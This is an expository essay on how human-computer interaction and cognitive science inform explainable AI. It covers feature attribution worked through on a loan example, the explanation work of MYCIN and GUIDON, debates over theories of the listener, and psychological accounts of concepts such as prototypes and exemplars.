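# Human-computer interaction and cognitive science in explainable AI research

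## What explainable AI is and where the human sciences entered it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people. It is needed mainly for machine-learning models, which derive their rules from data rather than from a programmer and can contain millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Hospitals, lenders and courts now use such models, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires that people affected by automated decisions receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Researchers disagree about how explainability relates to interpretability, transparency and intelligibility, though many use "interpretability" for the same aim. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, set that dispute aside and count any technical means of making AI understandable to people as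 XAI.

Because the definition of explainable AI refers to people, two disciplines that study people are relevant to it. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. Its researchers interview users, build prototypes and observe people trying them. Cognitive science draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to study thinking, and it has theories of how people form concepts and explain things to each other. Both disciplines use the notion of a mental model, which is a person's idea of how a system behaves. Someone who believes that a spam filter looks only at the sender's address has a mental model of the filter, and will be puzzled when it blocks a message from a friend. An explanation should improve the user's mental model. Whether it does depends on what the user already knows and why they want the explanation,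 so, as Liao and Varshney argue, showing users every detail of an AI model may not help them understand it.

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

A developer who wants an understandable system can choose a model that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules, or a linear formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The developer can instead train an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, and then apply a separate technique to explain it. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation.

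Liao and Varshney cite research in which readable models performed about as well as opaque ones, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features. This weakens the usual argument for opaque models, which is that they are more accurate. Opaque models are also attractive because they often need less hand-crafting of inputs and developers can get them off the shelf.

Most post-hoc techniques approximate the original model. In distillation, a developer trains a small, readable model to imitate the large one's predictions, and people study the small model instead. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes one case at a time, makes many slightly altered copies of it, runs them through the opaque model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Because the formula can depart from the original model, the explanation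 may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. Critics of post-hoc methods think this risk is reason enough to use readable models instead. A more pragmatic view is that how much approximation is tolerable depends on the purpose. Someone diagnosing a fault may need the actual causal chain, but a rough rule may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the next output.

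### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant as 0.5 × income − debt, with both figures in thousands, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12 scores 15 − 12 = 3, so the lender refuses her. This model is readable by design, so it is useful for trying out explanations, which anyone can check against the formula.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. These contributions need a baseline, and a common choice is the average applicant, who in this example has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and so a score of 10.

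| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference | Weight | Share in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −10 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Score | 3 | 10 | −7 | | −7 |

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular attribution method, divides credit among features using a rule from game theory. The idea is to start from the average applicant, swap in the real applicant's features one at a time, note how far each swap moves the score, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. Here the order makes no difference. Swapping income first takes the score from 10 to 5, and swapping debt next takes it to 3. Swapping debt first takes the score from 10 to 8, and swapping income next takes it to 3. Income gets −5 and debt gets −2 in either order. The method averages over orders because the results differ between them when features interact.

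A developer can use these numbers to check the model. Both have the expected sign, the shortfall in income matters more than the extra debt, and together they account for the whole gap of 7 between this applicant and the average one. If the model had also used postcodes, and the applicant's postcode had contributed −4, the developer would have had good reason to look for a fault in the data or for discrimination.

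The applicant learns much less from the attribution. It doesn't include the cut-off of 5, so she can't tell how close she came to being approved, or why she was refused. She also can't tell whether the lender has the correct figure for her debt, or why a thousand of debt counts for twice as much as a thousand of income. The contributions depend on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with someone who also scores 10 and has the same income of 30, but a debt of only 5, her income contributes 0 and her debt −7. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but each would give her a different idea of what went wrong.

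The same explanation can help one person but not another. Liao and Varshney observe that researchers often developed XAI algorithms without a particular use in mind, or mainly to help model developers inspect their own work. But people affected by a decision tend to want a way to contest it or to get a different one next time.

### What the builders of expert systems learned

Developers of medical software faced a version of this problem in the 1970s when they built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, developed at Stanford, which advised physicians on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. It eventually had about 450 if-then rules, many with a number for the strength of the evidence.

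MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to its builders' history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed, in LISP code, the rule the program was using. The group then saw that translating the rule into English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

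*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to rules that could settle it, and from those rules to the facts they required. It recorded each step in a tree. For example, if MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed this fact. The rule was that, given three laboratory findings already established, an infection from outside the hospital would point strongly (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved one level up the tree and showed that the family mattered for identifying the organism. Typing HOW moved down the tree to show where an established fact had come from.

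In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample was not representative of the profession, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 had Stanford connections, although the subgroups did not differ noticeably in what they demanded. A bigger limitation is that the survey measured what physicians thought they would want, not whether explanations helped them.

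Teaching was a harder test. William Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules. It gave a medical student a case, let the student ask for findings and draw conclusions, and compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979), Clancey calls MYCIN itself a passive teacher because students had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to discover its reasoning, and it had no record of what they already knew. GUIDON therefore kept a student model, which treated the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's.

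Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student. His example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth because it could give the right advice without that knowledge. The order of its questions was equally hard to explain. A student might wonder why the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, and often the only reason was that somebody had typed in one rule before another.

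Similarly, an applicant who sees the full loan formula, 0.5 × income − debt, still won't learn why anyone chose 0.5.

Supplying the missing reasons raised the question of where to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down to chemical bonding. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies when it connects with something the listener already understands, and most people already understand why black teeth are undesirable. He tried this idea on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, using a program that restated their conditions as steps in a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and produces symptoms. He also noticed that an explanation can be useful without being true. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists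 had discredited this story, but it still helped students remember the rule. I think this is the period's strongest challenge to judging explanations by their usefulness alone.

William Swartout points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a program translating its own code or steps into English can show what it did, but not why that was reasonable. The programmer needs the justification only while writing the code, and it never gets into the code itself. Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) presents a system that recorded how a program was built and drew its justifications from that record. He used it to re-implement an advisor on digitalis, a heart drug.

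MYCIN's builders found further faults when they reviewed its bad answers. The program did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to state every question in full, and it often misinterpreted them. A simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. Even so, almost all commercial expert systems of the 1980s adopted MYCIN's style of explanation, which was the easiest to build.

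### The return of the problem with deep learning

MYCIN could print the rules it used, but a deep neural network has no such rules. Researchers who returned to explanation in the 2010s therefore needed other ways to produce explanations, and they put most of their effort into algorithms. For image classifiers, they produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. For tables of data, they produced attributions like the one for the refused loan.

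*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists difficulties from earlier research that developers of XAI will recognise. Users want to know how a system works in general as well as why it did one particular thing. They also want to know the rationale behind a procedure and to try the system on their own cases, and they misread explanations in ways that only dialogue can correct. According to the paper, the output of newer interpretability tools does more to justify a system's architecture to other computer scientists than to make sense to people generally. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues have long argued for psychological methods, which may have influenced this judgement a little, but Liao and Varshney (2022), who worked in industrial research laboratories, also found few successful real-world applications despite the vast collection of algorithms.

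From about 2017, some researchers in the field were calling for explanation systems based on the social and cognitive sciences. Psychologists also joined the work, some of them through a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. William Clancey, who built GUIDON, belonged to a small group in the programme that presented psychological models of explanation to AI researchers, according to his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. In the programme's early scheme, the system generates an explanation, and the user receives it, understands it and performs better. Hoffman and colleagues contrast this with a large collection of cases in which people received explanations of how complex systems work. These people were actively trying to make sense of the system, and they used what they heard to explain it to themselves.

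By 2022 this line of work had a name, human-centred explainable AI, and a research community. Its researchers start from what particular users need to know and judge a technique by what it does for them. Liao and Varshney see HCI as already useful for choosing among existing techniques and exposing their faults in studies with real users. They are more cautious about using theories of human thinking to develop new techniques, an area they call nascent.

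### Explanations from language models

Large language models have since changed the form that explanations can take. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys two distinct uses. In the first, a language model puts another model's output into words. For example, when a medical model predicts that a patient will probably develop high blood pressure, the language model writes a short account for the doctor that mentions cholesterol, family history, age and weight. In the second, the language model explains itself by writing out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and the survey classes them as intrinsic interpretability, alongside models that are understandable by design.

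Language models improve on MYCIN by letting a user ask a question in ordinary words, follow it up, and request a simpler version of the answer. Bilal and colleagues warn that a model can present incorrect output convincingly, and they ask that explanations be factually accurate and logically coherent. An explanation can meet both conditions and still be unfaithful, describing a computation that never took place. For example, a language model might tell the refused applicant that her debt is too high for her income, at 40 per cent of it. The percentage is right and the reasoning is the sort that lenders use, but the scoring model doesn't compute a ratio. Another applicant, with an income of 100 and a debt of 40, has the same percentage but scores 10 and gets the loan.

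The same doubt applies to a chain of thought, which is harder to check because there is no one-line formula to compare it with. Grouping it with readable models assumes that the written steps produced the answer, and a reader can't establish that from the text, however sensible it looks.

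## Whether explaining a model requires a theory of the listener

An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model or because the person who receives it can't use it. A developer can look for misdescription by comparing the explanation with the model, as anyone can with the loan formula. But the developer has to know something about the applicant to tell whether they will understand the explanation. Researchers disagree about how much developers need to know and whether they should learn it from psychology.

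Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that explaining a model does require a theory of the listener. They borrow an analogy from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames badly designed software on leaving design decisions to programmers, who make products that suit themselves. Miller and colleagues think that most AI researchers are likewise building explanations for themselves. If anything, the problem is worse with explanations, because someone who misunderstands one may still be satisfied with it, whereas someone who can't find the print command knows that something is wrong and may complain.

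The paper doesn't set out its argument in steps, but it needs four premises:

1. An explanation succeeds only if someone understands it.
2. Whether a person understands it depends on what that person already knows and expects.
3. People who build models are poor judges of this.
4. The human sciences have tested findings about how people explain things to each other, and these findings apply to machines too.

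If all four hold, anyone explaining a model to people needs a theory of those people, and should start from the one the human sciences already have.

### Explanations without a lay audience

Miller and colleagues open with a remark by the psychologist Denis Hilton that "someone explains something to someone". On this view, releasing a model's numbers explains nothing until a person understands them. French law requires the disclosure of a model's parameters and operations in some circumstances. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) similarly expect disclosures under such laws to be meaningless to any user.

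But some research on models isn't meant for lay users. In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, divides interpretability into two branches. In interpretability for science, researchers run experiments on a neural network to find out in detail how it works. The goal of interpretability for responsible AI is to understand a model just well enough to use it safely. Kim compares the second to using a chainsaw. She doesn't fully understand how a chainsaw works, but she can learn from the manual how not to cut her finger, and she would rather have it than a handsaw she understands completely but needs five hours to fell a tree with.

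A researcher who discovers what some part of a network does has learned something, even if a loan applicant couldn't follow it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, defend this kind of work by separating two questions. The first, what counts as an explanation of a given phenomenon, is conceptual, and researchers can approach it with philosophical analysis and mathematics. The second, which of the possible explanations is good for a particular person, is empirical and requires studies with people. They add that without some answer to the first question, experimenters would have unlimited candidate explanations to test.

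Scientists are listeners too, but a theory of how they listen adds little, because they share a training and can run further checks themselves. The argument does not cover them anyway. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a long survey of the social-science research, concentrates on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened rather than on the general relationships that scientists look for. Miller and colleagues also do not want human experiments in every paper. The first premise therefore holds for explanations meant for people who have to use a model or live with its decisions. Researchers who claim to have helped those people need evidence from them. Such evidence is scarce if, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports, only 0.7 per cent of the literature includes tests of its explainability claims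 on people.

### What the listener brings

An explanation that helps a developer may be of little use to an applicant, as with the refused loan. *Explanation Perspectives from the Cognitive Sciences* (2020) makes the same point with a lending rule that people can use only if they know what the model's weights stand for.

A listener's expectations matter as well as their knowledge, and *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) measured their effect. Participants saw 89 pictures and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had labelled 30 of the pictures correctly and 59 incorrectly. The 41 people who saw only the pictures expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time, which suggests that they assumed the classifier saw what they saw. A second group of 46 also got a saliency map for each picture.

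The researchers' theory is that people read such a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. Other participants therefore marked the regions that mattered for each label. The theory then combines the viewer's starting guess with the resemblance between the two maps, using Bayes' rule:

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × e^(−λ(1 − s))

Here P(label) is the probability that the viewer gives the label before seeing the map, s is the similarity between the map shown and the one people would draw for that label, and λ sets how sharply a poor match lowers the label's score. In one trial, participants leaned towards "toaster" before seeing the map and towards "quill", the classifier's answer, afterwards. Suppose the starting guesses were 0.7 for toaster and 0.3 for quill, the map had a similarity of 0.2 to people's toaster drawings and 0.8 to their quill drawings, and λ was 5.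 Toaster then gets 0.7 × e^(−4), or about 0.013, and quill gets 0.3 × e^(−1), or about 0.110. Quill's share of the total is about 90 per cent.

The maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate on pictures that the classifier got wrong, but slightly less accurate on pictures it got right. The theory's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the accuracy of people's guesses across pictures. Some of that agreement probably comes from the starting guesses, which the researchers measured rather than predicted, but the full theory did significantly better than the starting guesses alone.

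These results support the second premise, but the theory describes the expectations of a typical viewer. The researchers excluded 103 of the 240 people who drew regions because their drawings strayed too far from the average, which the researchers took as a sign of inattention. They may be right, but the exclusions mean that the theory is not very informative about someone who really does see the picture differently.

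### Convincing and faithful explanations

Yang and colleagues could check their participants' answers against the label that the classifier had given. An experimenter who asks people only whether they like an explanation has no such check. Freiesleben and König describe the danger by distinguishing explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons. A language model's statement to the refused applicant that her debt is 40 per cent of her income is a justification, because it gives a good reason for a refusal that came about in another way.

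Saliency maps can go wrong in the same way. A map that highlights a cat's face is reassuring because people look at the face themselves. If developers prefer the technique that produces the most natural-looking maps, they fit the explanations to human intuition, and the maps may no longer be faithful to the model. Kim says that people are "very gullible" and that it is easy to get them to trust something. For her, the purpose of interpretability is to reveal when a system is not safe to use.

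Psychology can make this worse. Miller and colleagues report that people care more about whether an explanation is useful and relevant than about how likely it is to be true, and that they prefer simple explanations even when others are more probable. They suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is trust, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. A lender who followed this advice without checking the model could easily end up with the 40 per cent story.

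Human explanation is also a doubtful template because people often make a decision first and explain it afterwards, and the explanation may not be the true one. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, made this point in a 2017 interview quoted by Taylor and Taylor. He worried that a second AI system trained to explain the first would do so in the same way. Freiesleben and König agree that people do this but see no reason to accept it from machines.

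Using psychology to shape an explanation is safer once the developer has established what the model did and only has to choose how much of it to tell. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes making this choice separately for each user, in systems that reason in explicit steps. Based on its record of each user, the system would present the facts or inferences that the user was least likely to know or agree with, so two users with the same case could see different parts of the same reasoning. Leaving things out can still mislead, but choosing what will surprise the user at least works against flattery, because surprises occur where the user's beliefs differ from the system's reasoning.

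A psychological theory can also warn developers about explanations that are accurate but misleading. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 33 of the 89 maps made people's predictions worse. The researchers had anticipated that this could happen when a classifier reaches the right answer from an odd part of the picture, because a map that accurately shows that part leads people to expect a mistake. Checking the map against the classifier would not reveal this problem, since the map is accurate and the error is in how people interpret it.

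### Intuition, experiments and theory

Miller and colleagues give little direct evidence that model builders are poor judges of what other people will understand. Their count of articles shows that researchers seldom drew on social science, but it doesn't measure how often those researchers' intuitions were wrong. The history of expert systems offers stronger evidence, because Clancey knew MYCIN's rules well and was still surprised by how little its explanations could help a student.

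The obvious counterexample is LIME, which fits a simple formula around a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues developed it without building on social-science research. Miller and colleagues call the work remarkable and say that Ribeiro's team developed its own understanding of how people evaluate explanations through a series of experiments with users. But they argue that many other researchers won't be able to do this, or won't need to, and that existing social science is a sound place for them to start.

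The example weakens the argument's conclusion. Developers need evidence about their listeners, but they can collect it themselves, without a theory from psychology. The example doesn't show that intuition is enough, because Ribeiro and colleagues didn't rely on it.

Yang and colleagues think collecting evidence case by case won't be enough. User studies are expensive, new techniques appear quickly, and without a theory nobody knows whether a result for one technique will hold for another. But their theory hasn't made the work much cheaper so far, because people must draw regions on every picture before it can predict anything. They acknowledge that this limits its use until somebody can generate the drawings automatically. For now, a developer with one product and access to its users might do better to test explanations on those users directly.

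### From explaining people to explaining machines

Most of the psychological research that Miller surveys concerns how people explain human behaviour, so it may not apply to a model such as a loan formula. To argue that it does apply, Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people give human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the same terms that they use for one another. Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens, in *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly suggest that people may hold AI to the standards of human explanation. Those standards involve beliefs, desires and intentions, which people readily attribute to machines, perhaps wrongly.

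Yang and colleagues' results support part of this answer. They started from the assumption, taken from research on how people understand each other, that people expect others to think as they do. They found that people also expected this of an image classifier, which often led them to the wrong label. Research on how people understand each other can therefore predict what listeners will assume about a machine, including when they will be mistaken. It doesn't follow that an explanation should be phrased in terms of what the machine believes or wants.

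A further doubt concerns whose habits psychologists have studied. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, review evidence that people in individualist cultures, such as the United States, tend to explain behaviour by what is going on in someone's mind. People in more collectivist cultures, including those of India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, more often cite circumstances, roles and social norms. Someone who looks to the mind might say that a man robbed a bank because he wanted money, while someone who looks to circumstances might cite economic hardship.

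Peters and Carman argue that explanations of AI mostly suit people who tend to explain behavior by mental states. For example, one learning program told students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Peters and Carman's alternative wording is that the exercise matched most users at the student's level.

Peters and Carman also reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which researchers tested explanations of AI on people. In about 94 per cent of the studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit their results. Nearly half didn't report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Seventy-five of the 107 drew conclusions about users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had purely Western samples. Reviews of such studies often generalised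 too. Peters and Carman's examples of overly broad claims include Miller's claim that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event.

The figure for broad conclusions may overstate the problem, because a single unqualified sentence was enough to put a study in that group. A more serious gap is that none of the 206 studies compared how people react to the two styles of explanation. Peters and Carman say nobody yet knows whether people from different cultures would respond differently to these styles, and they warn against stereotyping whole countries.

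Their objection also depends on the step it is supposed to challenge, which is applying findings about how people explain human behaviour to explanations of machines. If such findings don't carry over, the cultural differences may not either. They also class an attribution such as "income: −5" with explanations that cite mental states, because it refers to something inside the model, but an applicant might just as well read it as a remark about her circumstances. The studies give good reason to distrust claims about what "people" want from an explanation. They show that researchers have tested too few kinds of listener, but not that a theory of the listener is unnecessary.

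Preferences also vary within a single study. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which dealt partly with health advice, 77 participants (11 per cent) commented on explanations that compared them with others, and disagreed about which comparisons they wanted. Some wanted the explanation to be only about themselves, because everyone's circumstances are different. Eight participants asked for more statistics and numbers. Four thought AI systems should do less, and explanations should be limited or left to human experts.

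### Listeners who do not want an explanation

All four premises assume that someone is listening, but Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people often aren't. They apply a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. If the overall estimate is negative, they avoid the information, and if it is zero, they ignore it.

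People get these estimates wrong in predictable ways. Someone who trusts a system because it is usually right sees no reason to read its explanations. Someone using an AI assistant for financial planning may skip the section on limitations because it would make them anxious. After a few weeks with an assistant, a user may feel that they know how it works and so be unprepared when it behaves differently.

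People can also want too much explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo imagine a user who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will let them change the outcome. If the outcome is beyond the user's control, the explanations take up attention without improving any decision. Beretta and Rinzivillo expect both problems to matter more with AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and could explain every one.

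This is a position paper with no new data, so it doesn't establish how often any of this happens. If it is right, a theory of the listener has to cover motives as well as knowledge. The second branch of interpretability would also be harder than Kim's chainsaw example suggests, because a manual protects only the people who read it. Beretta and Rinzivillo want designers to consider what users will want to know as well as what they should know. The two can conflict. If users avoid bad news, a designer who gives them only what they want to know will leave out the warnings.

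### Psychology as a way of studying the machine

Psychology can also contribute to explainable AI without any theory of the listener. Taylor and Taylor point out that psychologists have spent 150 years studying a black box, the human mind, by giving it carefully chosen inputs and measuring its outputs. In 1868 Franciscus Donders timed people's responses to different tasks and subtracted one time from another to work out the mental stages between stimulus and response. Taylor and Taylor want researchers to study AI models in the same way, by stating a hypothesis about why a model behaves as it does, working out what the hypothesis predicts for a new input, and trying to prove it wrong.

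Someone who could submit loan applications but couldn't see the formula might test the hypothesis that the lender refuses people only when their debt reaches 40 per cent of their income. An application with an income of 12 and a debt of 3 has a ratio of 25 per cent, so the hypothesis predicts approval. The model gives it a score of 6 − 3 = 3 and refuses it, so the hypothesis is false. This test uses psychology's methods to expose an unfaithful explanation, and its result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

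Wong and colleagues separate this use of psychology from their own interest in how people explain and predict behaviour. Even when the two kinds of theory share a vocabulary, researchers judge a scientific model of emotion by whether it reproduces people's emotional behaviour, and a theory of everyday thinking about emotion by whether it reproduces the explanations people give. In explainable AI, experiments on the machine yield a theory of the machine, which could be very useful to Kim's scientific branch without making anything clearer to the applicant.

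In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) warn that methods based on experiments with inputs and outputs, among which they count LIME, can produce plausible stories that fit a model's behaviour but aren't true of its workings. LIME might indicate that pointy ears are important when a model labels a picture "cat". But the model may have no internal representation of pointy ears, and then an engineer who wants to change its behaviour won't know which part to alter.

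Looking inside the network, as a neuroscientist looks inside a brain, isn't enough on its own either. A researcher may find a unit that becomes active whenever a picture contains pointy ears, but the unit may play no part in producing the label. Budding and Zednik recommend combining the two approaches. A good account of a model would then have to predict its behaviour and identify internal parts that researchers can change with predictable results.

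## How people form concepts, and explanation methods built on that

A concept is a mental category that people use to group things and draw inferences about them, such as pointy ears. Image classifiers take pixels as input, but Been Kim thinks that explanations in terms of pixels don't suit people. She told Quanta Magazine that people communicate in concepts, so they describe a photograph by saying that it shows a dog with really puffy hair, not by reading out the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. She gives a similar example in Lewis Åkerman's *Ask a Techspert* (2020), an interview on Google's blog. If a model labels a picture "cat", a map of the pixels that mattered may be a meaningless scatter, and a person would rather ask whether the whiskers or the paws mattered.

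Anyone who builds explanations out of concepts has to assume something about what a concept is. Psychologists have proposed four main accounts, which differ on what people have in their heads when they know what a dog is, and therefore on what would help someone learn an unfamiliar category.

### Definitions and typical members

The oldest account treats a concept as a definition. A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, so anything with those features is a triangle, and no triangle is a better example than another. Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin studied how people discover such rules in *A Study of Thinking* (1956). They laid out 81 cards that varied in four features, with three possibilities for each: the shape, colour and number of figures, and the number of borders. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red circles", and pointed out one card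 that fitted it. Participants then picked other cards, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. Some kept the first card as a reference and changed one feature at a time. If a card that differed only in colour didn't fit, colour was part of the rule.

These participants could find a rule because the experimenters had made one up. A rule for chairs is much harder to write, since some chairs have no legs and people sit on many things that aren't chairs. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well things represented their categories. They largely agreed that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. A definition of a bird can't explain this, because both meet it. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the members people rate as typical share the most features with the rest of the category.

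In Rosch's account, a concept is a prototype, a summary of what the members are usually like, and people put a new thing in the category whose prototype it most resembles. Michael Posner and Steven Keele had already found something similar with patterns of dots. They trained people to sort distorted versions of a few original patterns. People then sorted the originals well, although they had never seen them before.

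Rosch and her colleagues also noticed that one object belongs to categories at different levels, such as kitchen chair, chair and furniture. When asked to list features, people listed few for furniture, many for chairs, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. They also named pictures of objects at the middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. A developer could use this finding to decide whether an explanation should mention a spaniel, a dog or an animal. The methods described below instead take their categories from a dataset or from the user.

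### Remembered examples

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people may remember individual examples, called exemplars, instead of forming a summary. A new item then reminds them of the exemplars it resembles.

One of their experiments tested this idea against the prototype account. Participants learned to sort shapes with four features, such as colour and size, each of which had two possible values. Writing the values as 1 and 0, category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The typical member of A is 1111, because 1 is the more common value in every position. 1110 matches it in three positions and 1010 in only two, so people who use prototypes should find 1110 easier to learn. But 1010 is one feature away from two members of A and no member of B, while 1110 is one feature away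 from one member of A and two of B. People who rely on remembered examples should therefore confuse 1110 more often, and participants did make more mistakes on it.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary by degree. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* gives the rule: add up the new item's similarity to every exemplar of a category, and divide by its summed similarity to the exemplars of all categories. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, as Nosofsky (1988) describes in a reply to a critic. With a single feature, the probability of choosing category A for a new item x is

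P(A | x) = Σ e^(−|x − a|) ÷ Σ e^(−|x − j|)

where a runs over the exemplars of A and j over the exemplars of every category.

Suppose someone has learned two kinds of beetle that differ only in length. The A beetles were 2, 3 and 10 millimetres long, and the B beetles were 6, 7 and 8. A new beetle is 9.5 millimetres long. The prototype account assigns it to B because its length is closer to B's average of 7 than to A's average of 5. The exemplar account compares it with all six beetles instead of the two averages.

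| Remembered beetle | Kind | Distance from 9.5 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 7.5 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | A | 6.5 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | A | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
| 6 | B | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| 7 | B | 2.5 | 0.0821 |
| 8 | B | 1.5 | 0.2231 |

The similarities add up to 0.6086 for A and 0.3354 for B, so the probability of A is 0.6086 ÷ 0.9440, or about 0.64. Nearly all of A's total comes from one unusual beetle that can't be seen in the average.

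The result depends on how finely the person tells lengths apart. Nosofsky's full model multiplies each distance by a sensitivity setting, which is 1 in this calculation. At 0.5, the probability of A falls to about 0.47, so the exemplar account also favours B. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that stored exemplars can account for behaviour that seemed to need prototypes or rules if sensitivity and attention to different features can vary. This flexibility also makes the exemplar account hard to refute.

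The experiments also differ from everyday learning. The open textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* points out that participants usually see a few items over and over, which isn't how people learn about squirrels or chairs. People also learn about categories from general statements, which suggests that they keep some kind of summary. But the chapter describes people who had learned an explicit rule and still misclassified new items that resembled old ones. I suspect that people use both summaries and remembered examples, and that the balance depends on how many examples they have seen and how well they remember them.

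### Concepts as parts of theories

Prototype and exemplar accounts both depend on similarity, and similarity depends on which features count. Flannagan and colleagues (1986) noted that existing proposals made learning depend only on the examples presented, not on what people already expected.

Douglas Medin, who had proposed the exemplar theory, and Gregory Murphy argued in 1985 that concepts are part of people's theories of the world. In their example, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, and people conclude that he is drunk. They draw this conclusion because they know how alcohol affects judgement, even though few would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

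Lance Rips later showed experimentally that people don't always put an object in the category it most resembles. He asked people about a round object whose size was halfway between a large quarter and a small pizza. They thought it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size but quarters don't. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found evidence that explaining things helps learners apply prior knowledge when they judge how far a pattern extends.

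The theory account fits the problem Clancey found in MYCIN's tetracycline rule, which left out the theory that students needed. It is also the hardest account to turn into an algorithm, because someone has to supply the theory. Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked with examples.

### The Bayesian Case Model

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a program that sorts unlabelled data into groups. It explains each group by choosing one real item as the prototype and marking the features that matter for membership. In a collection of recipes, for example, it represented one group with "Generic Chili Recipe" and marked beer, chilli powder and tomato as the important ingredients.

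The program models new items as partial copies of prototypes. Each possible value of a feature has weight λ, except that if the feature matters for the group, the prototype's value has weight λ(1 + c). In an example with cartoon faces, the researchers set λ to 1 and c to 50. Suppose there are three possible colours, the group's prototype is green, and colour matters for the group. Green then has a weight of 51 and the other two colours have 1 each, so a member of the group has about a 96 per cent chance of being green. If colour doesn't matter, each colour has a one in three chance.

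The program starts with a random grouping, then repeatedly revises the groups, prototypes and important features to fit one another. An item can also take features from several prototypes. For example, someone's film list might combine the horror films of a typical horror fan with the action films of a typical action fan.

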